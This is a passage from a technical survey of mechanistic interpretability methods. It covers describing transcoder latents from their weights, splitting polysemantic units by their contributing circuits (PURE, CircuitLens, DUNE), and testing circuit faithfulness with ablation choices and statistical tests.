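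Another option is to leave the connections as they are and consider fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 addition problems and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Latents for individual numbers fed latents for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which fed latents for the sum. This method still uses data, but only to choose which latents to include.

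*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns from data which connections matter. On a toy model of interference, keeping only the connections it ranked highest gave a lower loss than keeping all of them.

### WeightLens

WeightLens, a method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Insights*, describes a transcoder latent from its weights and uses the model only to check the result. It starts at the first layer and works upwards:

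1. Compute the latent's de-embedding and keep the tokens whose scores are outliers, meaning more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. A similar calculation with the decoder vector and the output matrix gives the tokens that the latent promotes.
2. Calculate the latent's connections to all latents in earlier layers. Keep those more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and add the tokens in their descriptions to the list of candidates.
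3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and keep the token only if it activates the latent.
4. Merge different forms of the same word. The promoted tokens can be added to the description, but step 3 cannot check them.

The third step is essential because many connections pass the second step's threshold by chance. If a layer's 16,384 connections followed a normal distribution, about 22 of them would exceed 3 standard deviations. A latent in layer 20 would then have over 400 accidental connections.

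A latent in layer 20 of Gemma that responds to "all" shows why the method also needs the second step. Its highest-scoring tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it has a very strong connection to a latent in layer 18 whose highest-scoring tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". The layer 20 latent inherits these tokens, and they pass the check. The same connection appears in a circuit traced on "The team completed all".

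Testing the tokens individually also helps filter out false leads. For example, a layer 21 latent for insects that live on plants has one of its strongest connections to a latent for questions and FAQ pages.

WeightLens found at least one valid input token for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures overstate how many latents it fully explains. For example, one latent in layer 3 of Gemma responds both to the word "receptor" and to Python code for drawing plots. WeightLens found "receptor" but rejected "plots" and "plotted" because those words don't activate the latent outside code. Neuronpedia's automatic description mentions only the plotting code.

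The FADE scores show the same weakness more generally. In all ten Gemma layers tested, WeightLens descriptions had higher average Clarity than Neuronpedia's but lower Purity. The tokens WeightLens lists activate the latents, but the latents also respond to other inputs.

The share of latents that WeightLens can describe also depends on depth. In Gemma and Llama, it is highest in the early layers, falls in the middle and partly recovers later. Layer 12 of Gemma is the hardest to read from weights, even though only about six of its latents are active on each token. This is because most of the layer's latents respond to very specific contexts. GPT-2 small has no drop in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use to encode word order by rotating queries and keys.

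WeightLens misses context-dependent latents for two reasons. First, it tests tokens one at a time, and a single token cannot activate a latent that needs several inputs at once. In the two-dimensional example, the year and the bracket would each fail the test, because either one alone leaves the target below zero. Second, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and the amount depends on where those heads attend in a particular text. The direct connections between latents don't include these paths through attention.

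Latents that WeightLens could not describe also tended to have worse activation-based descriptions, so context-dependent latents seem harder to describe by either method.

### What a latent does once it is active

WeightLens does not apply directly to SAE latents, because the model's own MLPs lie between an SAE latent and later ones. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid this obstacle by comparing each latent with the parts of the model that can read or write the same residual stream directly. They use four projections:

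- The encoder vector and the token embeddings, to find tokens that might activate the latent.
- The decoder vector and the output matrix, to find tokens that it promotes.
- The decoder vector and each query matrix in the next layer, to find how the latent changes what a token attends to.
- The decoder vector and each key matrix in the next layer, to find how it changes which later tokens attend to it.

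A latent counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and the scores are concentrated on few tokens. The test for attention simulates a competition among all the latents in the dictionary. A latent is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, it would give over 95% of its attention to just ten others.

Three patterns emerged across the layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B:

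- **Semantic latents.** In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for reading and predicting tokens, they are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. Llama uses separate matrices, and its latents divide into two groups. Those that recognise input tokens are common in the early layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model, while those that predict output tokens increase from near zero to over half of the final layer.
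- **Attention.** The raw attention scores between latents are largest in the middle layers of both models.
- **The relationship between the two.** Semantic latents that predict outputs usually have weaker attention scores than other latents. In Llama's early layers, those that recognise inputs can have stronger ones.

To test these readings, Liu and Deng ablated semantic latents on the texts that activated them most strongly. This changed the score of the token each latent was supposed to promote by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a non-semantic latent that was active at the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length changed the score by about 0.02 to 0.13. In every layer tested, ablating a query specialist changed the attention pattern more than ablating a matched latent in at least 93% of pairs.

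They argue against judging a latent only by when it activates, because a list of activating texts shows correlations but not what would change in the model if the latent were absent. Two latents might be active on the same texts while one promotes a word and the other directs an attention head to an earlier token. An analyst who insists on a semantic description for both will miss the second one's role.

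This matters for a feature circuit because a latent that makes the semicolon attend to the year may have no direct connection to the citation latent. The query and key projections could help find such a latent. But the simulated competition includes every latent in the dictionary, while only a few hundred might be active on a real token, so a component that acts as a specialist in the simulation may behave differently on real text.

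The evidence is also weaker for what activates a latent, which is the main concern here. Liu and Deng point out that ablation removes what a latent writes, so it cannot test what the latent reads. They had a language model judge whether the highest-scoring input tokens shared a meaning, but a list that does could still contain tokens that don't activate the latent. Adding WeightLens's check on individual tokens would be useful.

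### Which features need data

Weights are most useful for a feature that responds to particular tokens, either directly or through a strong connection to an earlier token latent. The analyst then needs only a short forward pass for each candidate token, plus some ordinary text to check for other meanings. Such features are most common in early layers.

Interpreting a feature that depends on context requires data from the start. Turner and colleagues describe a latent in their one-layer model that activates strongly only on newlines, typically in repetitive blocks of code. From the weights alone, it seems to be a position detector, because its largest positive connections are to token positions and its connection to the newline token is weak. On real text, however, position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels the direct position input.

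The latent gets its signal from attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". Spaces and tabs attend to similar tokens, but their strong negative connections to the latent keep it inactive. Turner and colleagues found this by ranking connections by their measured effect and then examining the attention inputs on real text.

For features like this, the weights can still suggest inputs that were not in any traced text. If the biology latent is strongly connected to a chemistry latent, an analyst can write a sentence about chemistry and see whether the biology latent activates.

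## Splitting a mixed unit by the circuits that drive it

If a unit responds to both citations and Korean text, a list of its strongest connections mixes the inputs for both. But only some of those inputs are active on any one text. A citation should activate the unit through parts of the model that detect years and brackets, and a Korean sentence through parts that detect Korean characters. If so, an analyst can record which parts contribute on each text, group the texts by those parts, and find a separate circuit for each group.

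For example, suppose a year detector, a bracket detector and a Korean detector contribute (2, 1, 0) to the unit on one citation and (1.8, 1.2, 0) on another. On two Korean sentences, they contribute (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0.1, 2.9). The unit's activation is 3 all four times, so it doesn't distinguish citations from Korean text, but the contributions fall into two groups that do.

### Clustering images by their contributors

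Dreyer and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers. Their method, PURE, works on one neuron k at a time:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each image, estimate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed, using gradient times activation: Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A_k/∂Aᵢ.
3. Sort the resulting vectors into a chosen number of clusters, usually two, with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
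4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, compute the contributions and find the nearest centre.

The network itself doesn't change. PURE only labels each activation with one of the neuron's meanings.

The researchers tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. PURE split one neuron in ResNet-50 into a part that responds to printed letters and a part that responds to orcas. They compared PURE with activation clustering, an earlier method that groups the same images by the activations of all neurons in the target's layer. PURE's clusters were better separated than those from activation clustering, as measured by the distances between CLIP embeddings described earlier. They were almost as well separated as clusters computed from the cropped images with DINOv2, a large image model. PURE also did better than activation clustering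 when both methods used three, four or five clusters.

Dreyer and colleagues attribute this advantage to the fact that a layer's activations reflect everything in the image, while the contributions reflect only what matters to the neuron. For example, one neuron detects vegetation on the horizon, and some of its images also contain aeroplanes or boats. These objects make the layer's activations very different, even though the neuron is detecting the same thing. The same should be true of text. A citation in a medical paper and one in a history book produce different activations across a layer, but a citation neuron may have the same contributors in both.

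PURE sometimes fails when many of the top images show the same kind of object. For one neuron, the images of lacewings had such similar contributions that the clusters no longer matched the visual concepts. In another case, the researchers think PURE was right and CLIP was wrong. CLIP separates images of dogs from images of toy windmills, but the neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both the windmills and the dogs' ears.

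### Comparing sets of contributors in a language model

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a version for transcoder latents called CircuitLens. Transcoder attributions let it search for contributors in all earlier layers, not just the one below. It takes 100 texts from across the latent's range of activations and lists the contributors on each. A contributor is either an earlier latent, or an attention head paired with the distance to the token it copied from. CircuitLens drops heads and latents that don't contribute significantly or that appear in too few of the texts.

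It then compares the set of contributors S on every pair of texts by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

The similarity between two texts' circuits is the number of contributors they share, divided by the number that appear in either. In GPT2-small, the citation latent received the year through a head in layer 5 on one text and a head in layer 2 on another. If a semicolon latent and a bracket latent also contributed on both texts, the similarity would be 2/4 = 0.5.

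Suppose the bracket information instead arrives through an attention head, from six tokens back in one text and nine in the other. CircuitLens counts these as different contributors, so the texts share only the semicolon latent and the similarity drops to 1/5 = 0.2. A longer surname could therefore make the same mechanism look like a different one.

The last step uses DBSCAN, which builds clusters from texts with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated texts as outliers. (The paper's appendix instead names HDBSCAN, a related algorithm.) The analyst sets the maximum distance between neighbours but not the number of clusters. A language model then describes each cluster and combines the descriptions. It receives only the tokens that contributed to the activation or that the latent influenced in the output.

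The clusters revealed several uses of a latent in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. One cluster contained texts about anatomy, where the latent was active on words like "in" and "our" and helped the model predict a body part next. The latent's contributors there included latents for joints, arms and medical procedures on animals. Another cluster contained expressions with dashes, such as "first-in-first-out", and the contributors included latents for dashes. Looking only at the top activations might have missed some of these uses.

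The average number of clusters varied greatly between the four layers examined:

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Clusters per latent | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | Most latents respond to particular tokens |
| 7 | 4.5 | Few latents have only one cluster |
| 12 | 2.8 | Many latents have one cluster or a large number |
| 21 | 2.95 | Fewer extreme cases than layer 12 |

Layer 0 has almost nothing upstream except its own attention heads, so the method has little to separate. Golimblevskaia and colleagues interpret the figure for layer 7 as clear evidence of polysemantic latents. But 4.5 clusters don't necessarily represent 4.5 concepts, as latent 619 in layer 12 shows.

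The examples within each of this latent's clusters have something in common, but the words that activate the latent show no overall pattern. A pattern appears only in the tokens that contributed through attention, where the text has either explicitly mentioned the thing being referred to or marked it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The latent therefore seems to detect references to particular, identifiable things. That is arguably one concept with several circuits, and the researchers suggest that their clusters include both main circuits and sub-circuits.

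There is some evidence that CircuitLens improves descriptions. The researchers compared it with a method that describes latents from their top activations, using the same large text collection for both. CircuitLens had higher average Clarity in all ten layers tested, but higher Purity in only four. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because CircuitLens also hides irrelevant tokens from the language model.

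### Splitting the weights

PURE and CircuitLens sort inputs but leave the mixed unit unchanged. An analyst who wants to steer one of the unit's meanings, or use it as the target of a circuit, needs a separate unit for that meaning.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used labelled training images to create such units for image classifiers. They looked for a channel (a filter's map of activations) that mattered to two classes, and averaged the contributions from the layer below for each class. They treated the channel as mixed if the cosine similarity between the two averages was below 0.5. One ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers had a similarity of 0.47.

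They then make two copies of the channel and remove from each the connections that matter mainly to the other class. Connections that matter to both remain in both copies, so a third channel subtracts the duplicates. Across all the mixed channels in the second-to-last layer, the first copy's average activation was 114% of the original's on images of its own class and −9% on the other class. The second copy's figures were 125% and −21%. The separation was incomplete, as faint cauliflower patterns still appeared in an image optimised to activate the clock channel, perhaps because of the shared connections.

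DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, works without labels or the third channel. It applies to units that are a linear function of the layer below, before any activation function, so each lower part's contribution is exactly its activation multiplied by its weight. DUNE computes these contributions for the unit's strongest activations, rescales each resulting vector to length 1, clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, and averages each cluster into a representative vector.

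The representatives determine how to divide the weights. If one cluster's value for a lower part exceeds every other cluster's by a large enough margin, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight for that part. If several clusters' values exceed the rest, their subunits share the weight equally. If no cluster or group stands out, all the subunits share it.

Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1, 1) from a year detector, a Korean detector and a punctuation detector, and no bias. The three detectors have activations (1, 0, 1) on citations and (0, 1, 1) on Korean sentences. The contributions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which become about (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. If the winner must be more than twice as large as its rival, the citation subunit wins the year detector and the Korean subunit wins the Korean detector. Neither wins the punctuation detector, because 0.71 is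 less than twice 0.45. The weights become:

- citation subunit: (2, 0, 0.5)
- Korean subunit: (0, 1, 0.5)

On a citation, with input (1, 0, 1), the subunits have activations of 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 3. The sum matches the original activation for every input because the two weight vectors add up to the original unit's weights, (2, 1, 1). Bağcı and colleagues also divide any bias between the subunits, so replacing the unit with them doesn't change what the model computes.

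The Korean subunit still has an activation of 0.5 on the citation because of the shared punctuation detector. With a looser margin, that detector would belong entirely to the Korean subunit, and the weights would be (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The Korean subunit's activation on the citation would then be 1. DUNE tries 20 margins for each unit and chooses the one that best separates each subunit's activations on its own cluster from its activations on the others.

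### How well the subunits work

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer. The units were the 768 coordinates of the last MLP layer's output, and the parts below them were the 3,072 neurons inside that MLP. Since an MLP's output has no preferred axes, these units were likely to be mixed.

The coherence score below is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, measured in DINOv2's representation and weighted by activation. The prediction score is the correlation, on new images, between a unit's activation and the activation predicted from a single concept. Both are multiplied by 100.

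| Units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Units with randomly divided weights | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Transcoder latents | 35.8 | 17.2 |
| Archetypal SAE latents | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE latents | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE with k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| DUNE with HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 |

(Archetypal and Matching Pursuit are two recent types of SAE.)

The random division serves as a control. Its subunits also add up exactly to the original, but they are no more coherent than the original units. Exact summation therefore guarantees that nothing is lost, but not that any subunit is pure. Grouping the contributions gives the DUNE subunits their better scores.

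DUNE's advantage over SAEs varied between models. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE raised the prediction score only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit SAE reached 33.0.

The researchers tested selective steering in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, on 2,955 image-object pairs. For each pair, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and found the subunits that contributed most to answering "yes" rather than "no". They then suppressed those subunits and had the model describe the image again. A good intervention would remove the cake from the description and keep the other objects.

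At one setting, zeroing DUNE subunits removed the target from 54% of descriptions and kept 67% of the other objects. The best-scoring SAE setting removed the target from 53% and kept 60%, and the best setting for the original units removed it from 55% and kept only 41%. The subunits gave better control than the alternatives, but a third of the other objects still disappeared.

Results on language models were less clear. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, one unit responded to web styling, conversation and much else. DUNE split it into 24 subunits, including one for discussions of the Middle East and one for the dates in error logs. A language model wrote descriptions of the units, which were scored on how well they predicted when each unit was active. Descriptions of DUNE subunits scored 75.9, up from 62.1 for the original units, but those of latents from one of the SAEs scored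 80.7.

In another test, DUNE subunits scored almost no better than the original units. A language model was given four passages that activated a unit or subunit and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20.8% of the time for DUNE subunits and 20.3% for the original units. Random guessing would score 20%. The DUNE score rose to 38.3% when only activations above 75% of a subunit's maximum counted as active.

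This difference makes sense because an SAE or transcoder latent is exactly zero on most inputs, while a DUNE subunit is a weighted sum with no threshold, so it is nonzero on nearly every token. Its strong activations may share a concept even when its weak ones don't. An analyst who wants a circuit for one subunit should therefore decide what strength counts as active, or the circuit will also have to account for many weak activations.

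### Routes that separate further back

PURE and DUNE compare contributions only one layer back, so they can't separate two concepts that reach the target through the same mixed neuron. The difference would show up one step further back, in that neuron's own contributors.

Looking further back also has a drawback. Early parts, such as token detectors, can differ between texts that later parts process in the same way. The image subcircuits for terriers and metal cylinders shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged later, so the right depth may vary between features. Dreyer and colleagues leave clustering by whole circuits to future work. CircuitLens searches all earlier layers, but its sets of contributors don't include the connections between them.

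Some contributors are also very common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three latents in layers 6 to 8 that contributed on most inputs to two quite different targets, and could not interpret them. Suppose these three contribute on both a citation and a Korean sentence, and each text also has two contributors of its own. The Jaccard similarity is then 3/7, or about 0.43, even though none of the shared contributors reveals what the texts mean. CircuitLens drops contributors that are too rare, but giving less weight to those that are too common would also be sensible.

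### How many clusters there really are

Because k-means always returns the requested number of clusters, PURE can split a neuron that has only one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues also show neurons that appear to have three meanings, which two clusters cannot separate properly. They conclude that most neurons in the layers they studied are fairly pure, though a few hundred of the 2,048 from ResNet-50 show clearer signs of mixing.

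One remedy is to compare the clusters with those that chance would produce. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) score whether the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly form distinct groups. Their index combines three measures, each calibrated separately against a null baseline: the quality of the clusters, how well they match labelled categories, and how much they differ in meaning according to CLIP. In ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. For clusters of contributors, an analyst could build a similar baseline by shuffling each contributor's values across the inputs and clustering again.

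DBSCAN and HDBSCAN don't need the number of clusters in advance, but the number they find still depends on their settings. In the same DINOv2 layer, DUNE produced an average of about 4 subunits per unit from the 60,000 strongest activations and 8 from the 400,000 strongest. Reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 increased the average from 8 to 11.4. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings so that the total number of subunits would match the size of the SAE dictionaries they compared against. Finding 24 subunits in a unit therefore doesn't show that it represents 24 concepts.

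### Splitting too finely

Even a repeatable cluster may be only part of a concept. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a latent that responds mainly to colours, often in descriptions of clothing. With the maximum distance between neighbours set to 0.7, the method made one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, and treated a blue frock, white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. At 0.8, all of these formed a single cluster.

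The researchers consider the single cluster clearer, since all the inputs share contributors for colours and materials. But 0.7 was their standard setting, so the cluster counts in the table above probably include many fragments like these. If distance is one minus similarity, as is usual, two texts are neighbours at 0.7 only if their similarity is at least 0.3. The two citations with brackets at different distances had a similarity of 0.2, so they would be neighbours at 0.8 but not at 0.7.

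Coherence scores can't reliably detect this problem, because items in smaller groups are usually more alike. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the images in each cluster generally became more similar. The distance between clusters often fell as well, which suggests that the extra clusters were splitting single concepts rather than separating different ones. DUNE's subunits for the Gemma unit include one for HTML tags and page classes and another for font styles in web design. These may be useful distinctions or two pieces of the same feature, and we can't tell which from a list of strong examples.

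Members of a group can share a meaning without sharing a mechanism. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, compared grouping by meaning with grouping by mechanism for answers written by Qwen3-8B. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they computed an embedding of its meaning and a vector of how much each transcoder latent in the question contributed to it. Clusters that were clean by one measure could be poor by the other. Some answers had similar meanings but different contributing latents, and others showed the reverse pattern.

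This is evidence about outputs rather than about a feature inside the model, but it weakens the assumption that each concept has its own circuit. Cho and colleagues therefore cluster by both measures at once, minimising

H + β [γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism]

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters. Each D measures how much the members of a cluster differ. Raising β gives more and smaller clusters, while γ sets the relative importance of meaning and mechanism. The resulting clusters had the lowest combined difference in 94% of settings compared with k-means on either measure alone, which is unsurprising because k-means doesn't minimise the combination.

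The formula could also cluster the inputs to a single feature. With γ = 0, it would group them only by circuit, and with γ = 1, only by meaning. If a split appears at both extremes, the unit probably has two meanings with separate circuits. If it appears only when γ is near 0, the feature may have one meaning but more than one circuit. This might happen with a citation latent that gets the year through different heads. The analyst should then keep the feature as one target and include each route in its circuit.

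## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the feature

Whichever method produced the circuit, the analyst still has to check it against the model. Two experiments do most of the work. One runs the circuit with every other part below the target ablated. The other ablates only the circuit and leaves the rest running. Between them they address four properties:

- Sufficiency: the circuit alone reproduces the target's activation.
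- Necessity: the activation falls when the circuit is removed.
- Completeness: little of the activation survives that removal.
- Minimality: no part of the circuit could be dropped without changing the result.

### The normalised score

An activation of 6.6 means little without knowing what the full model gives and what remains when everything is ablated. Marks and colleagues and *MIB* therefore use the score

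(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is an average over inputs. They apply it to the model's output, but it works equally well for a feature. Suppose the target's mean activation is 8 in the full model, 1 with everything upstream ablated, and 6.6 for the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is (6.6 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 0.8.

Now suppose that removing only the circuit lowers the mean to 4.5. The same formula gives (4.5 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 0.5. Removing the circuit halves the effect, so the circuit matters but is incomplete. Removing a complete circuit would give a score of 0.

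If every part added its own contribution to the target, the two scores would sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.3, which suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model are partly redundant. A sum below 1 suggests that the circuit depends on something outside it. For example, with the earlier target ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5), a circuit containing only u₁ scores 0, and so does the rest of the model.

Redundancy can mean that a second route was contributing all along, or that a backup took over only after the circuit was removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT2-small's circuit for choosing between two names. Ablating the heads that normally copy the right name had an effect of 0.14, while ablating their backups had an effect of 0.74. When the researchers also held random sets of downstream parts at their original values, so that those parts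 could not compensate, the effects became 1.16 for the copying heads and 0.60 for the backups. An analyst could do the same for a feature. If the surviving 4.5 drops to nearly 1 once the other parts are held fixed, most of it came from backups. But holding parts fixed also blocks any real influence the circuit has through them, so this test should supplement the ordinary one rather than replace it.

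Tests of sufficiency and necessity can favour different circuits. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* learns which parts preserve the output when the rest are patched, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues train JuntaLearner to find the parts whose removal does the most damage. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the first method's circuits were more faithful in eight, and removing the parts JuntaLearner found did more damage in twelve.

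Each experiment can also start from a text where the feature is inactive. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four combinations, which for a feature become:

| Starting text | Activations to overwrite | Source of the new values | Result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | The circuit | Inactive text | Feature switches off |
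| Feature active | Everything else | Inactive text | Feature stays on |
| Feature inactive | The circuit | Active text | Feature switches on |
| Feature inactive | Everything else | Active text | Feature stays off |

The second and third rows both test sufficiency, but the third is more lenient. It copies the circuit's activations into an inactive run, where their effects can spread through connections outside the circuit. Overwriting everything else, as in the second row, forces the information to travel through the circuit.

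### Agreement on individual inputs

A normalised score compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the feature's activation is always 8 and the ablated baseline is 0, a circuit that gives 16 on half the texts and 0 on the other half gets a perfect score of 1.

Miller and colleagues retested the two-names circuit and found that its scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaging across prompts before dividing also gave much lower scores than dividing for each prompt and then averaging.

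The analyst should therefore compare activations input by input. Correlation, absolute error and agreement on when the feature fires can give quite different verdicts. Take six inputs on which the target's activations are 8, 6, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and three imaginary circuits:

| Circuit | Activations | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Agreement on firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strength | 4, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
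| Fires on a near miss | 8, 6, 4, 5, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 5 of 6 |
| Slightly active everywhere | 8.5, 6.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 of 6 |

The half-strength circuit correlates perfectly with the feature and fires at the right times, but has the largest error of the three. The third circuit has the smallest error but is always active.

Absolute error should be the main measure because it is the closest to what the pruning objective minimises. Correlation is a useful second measure. A circuit with high correlation and a large error may contain the right mechanism at the wrong strength, whereas low correlation suggests that something is missing from the circuit.

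The test needs to include inputs where the feature is inactive, as the second circuit shows. That circuit would score perfectly on every measure if tested only on the first three inputs. It fails only on the near miss, possibly because it lacks an inhibitory connection like the one that keeps the "starts with S" latent at zero on "short".

The normalised score can't be used on silent inputs alone, because the formula divides zero by zero when the activation is zero both in the full model and with everything ablated. Absolute error and agreement on whether the feature fires still work, but even an empty circuit would do well on these measures on random text. It is therefore better to report results separately for active inputs, near misses and random text.

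For circuits that explain tasks, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) similarly divides *MIB*'s inputs into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. On one set of science questions, Gemma was wrong on 237 of 586 test items. An average over all 586 could hide the fact that a circuit accounts for the correct answers but not the mistakes.

### What to put in place of the ablated parts

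The three common ways to ablate everything outside the circuit differ in what replaces each activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation uses its average over a collection of texts. Resampling ablation copies its value from a different text, usually a matched one.

Zero ablation deletes everything a part contributes, including anything that is the same on every input. The other two delete only what varies across the chosen texts. Suppose a bracket detector contributes 3 to the target on every citation and 0.1 on average in ordinary text. The table shows what remains of its contribution after ablation:

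| Ablation | Remaining contribution |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.1 |
| Mean over citations | 3 |
| Resampling from "(Poeck, Berlin; Rinn, London)" | 3 |

A circuit that omits the bracket detector will do badly with the first two and may do well with the others. The last test is valid, but it covers only what distinguishes a citation from another bracketed list.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic methods that used resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit too, all three methods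 recovered it perfectly.

They also scored the published two-names circuit in several ways. The original researchers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole nodes at particular token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Across the combinations, the circuit's scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

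The choice of ablation method changes the baseline as well as the circuit's score. In a test where Pythia-2.8B chose an athlete's sport from three options, mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the copied activations came from an athlete in a different sport and led the model to the wrong answer.

Later work found that the choice can also reverse the ranking of methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six methods on the two-names task in GPT2-small using their software library, CircuitKIT:

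| Method | Score with resampling | Score with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP (integrated gradients along an adaptive path) | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EAP-GP ties for first place with resampling but comes fifth with zero ablation, while CD-T rises from fourth to first. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with discovering such reversals, but the earlier paper shows that scores change for a given circuit, not that methods change places. (ACDC's low scores partly reflect the set-up, which forced its edges into a fixed number of nodes.)

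The largest disagreement came from a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 with resampling and −2.61 with zero ablation. The negative score means that the isolated circuit leaned further towards compliance than the full model does on harmless requests. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1, as some evaluations do, would have hidden this.

For a single feature, the most informative pair of tests is resampling from near misses and mean ablation over ordinary text. Resampling tests whether the circuit can distinguish near misses from inputs that activate the feature, and mean ablation tests whether it also contains the general conditions for the feature. Zero ablation is a useful stress test, but a low score may only mean that the remaining parts received inputs unlike their normal ones.

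### Statistical tests

A circuit that scores 0.8 might score only 0.1 higher than a random circuit of the same size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of a good circuit into statistical tests, three of which are deliberately strict.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, within 10 percentage points of 50%. For a feature, the circuit's activation should be higher than the model's about as often as it is lower. The half-strength circuit would fail because its active values are always too low. The circuit that alternates between 16 and 0 would pass, so the test needs to be used with a measure of error. Inputs where both activations are zero should be left out, since neither is higher.

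The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether what remains still varies with the original model's performance. This would help interpret the 4.5 that remained in the earlier example. If the value is 4.5 on every input, it might just be a constant offset. If it rises and falls with the original activation, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

The minimality test removes one edge at a time and measures the change. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure that change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. An edge is unnecessary if removing it causes no more change than removing one of the randomly added edges. The test corrects for the number of edges examined, since with enough edges some would look unnecessary by chance.

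They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a war's end year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

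About half of the edges in the end-year circuit and 20% of those in the two-names circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass only means that the test did not detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The two-names and end-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

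However, damage was an unreliable measure. With resampling, but not with zero ablation, removing the two-names or end-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. A circuit that passes a removal test under resampling should therefore have to pass it under another form of ablation too.

### Readable circuits and their scores

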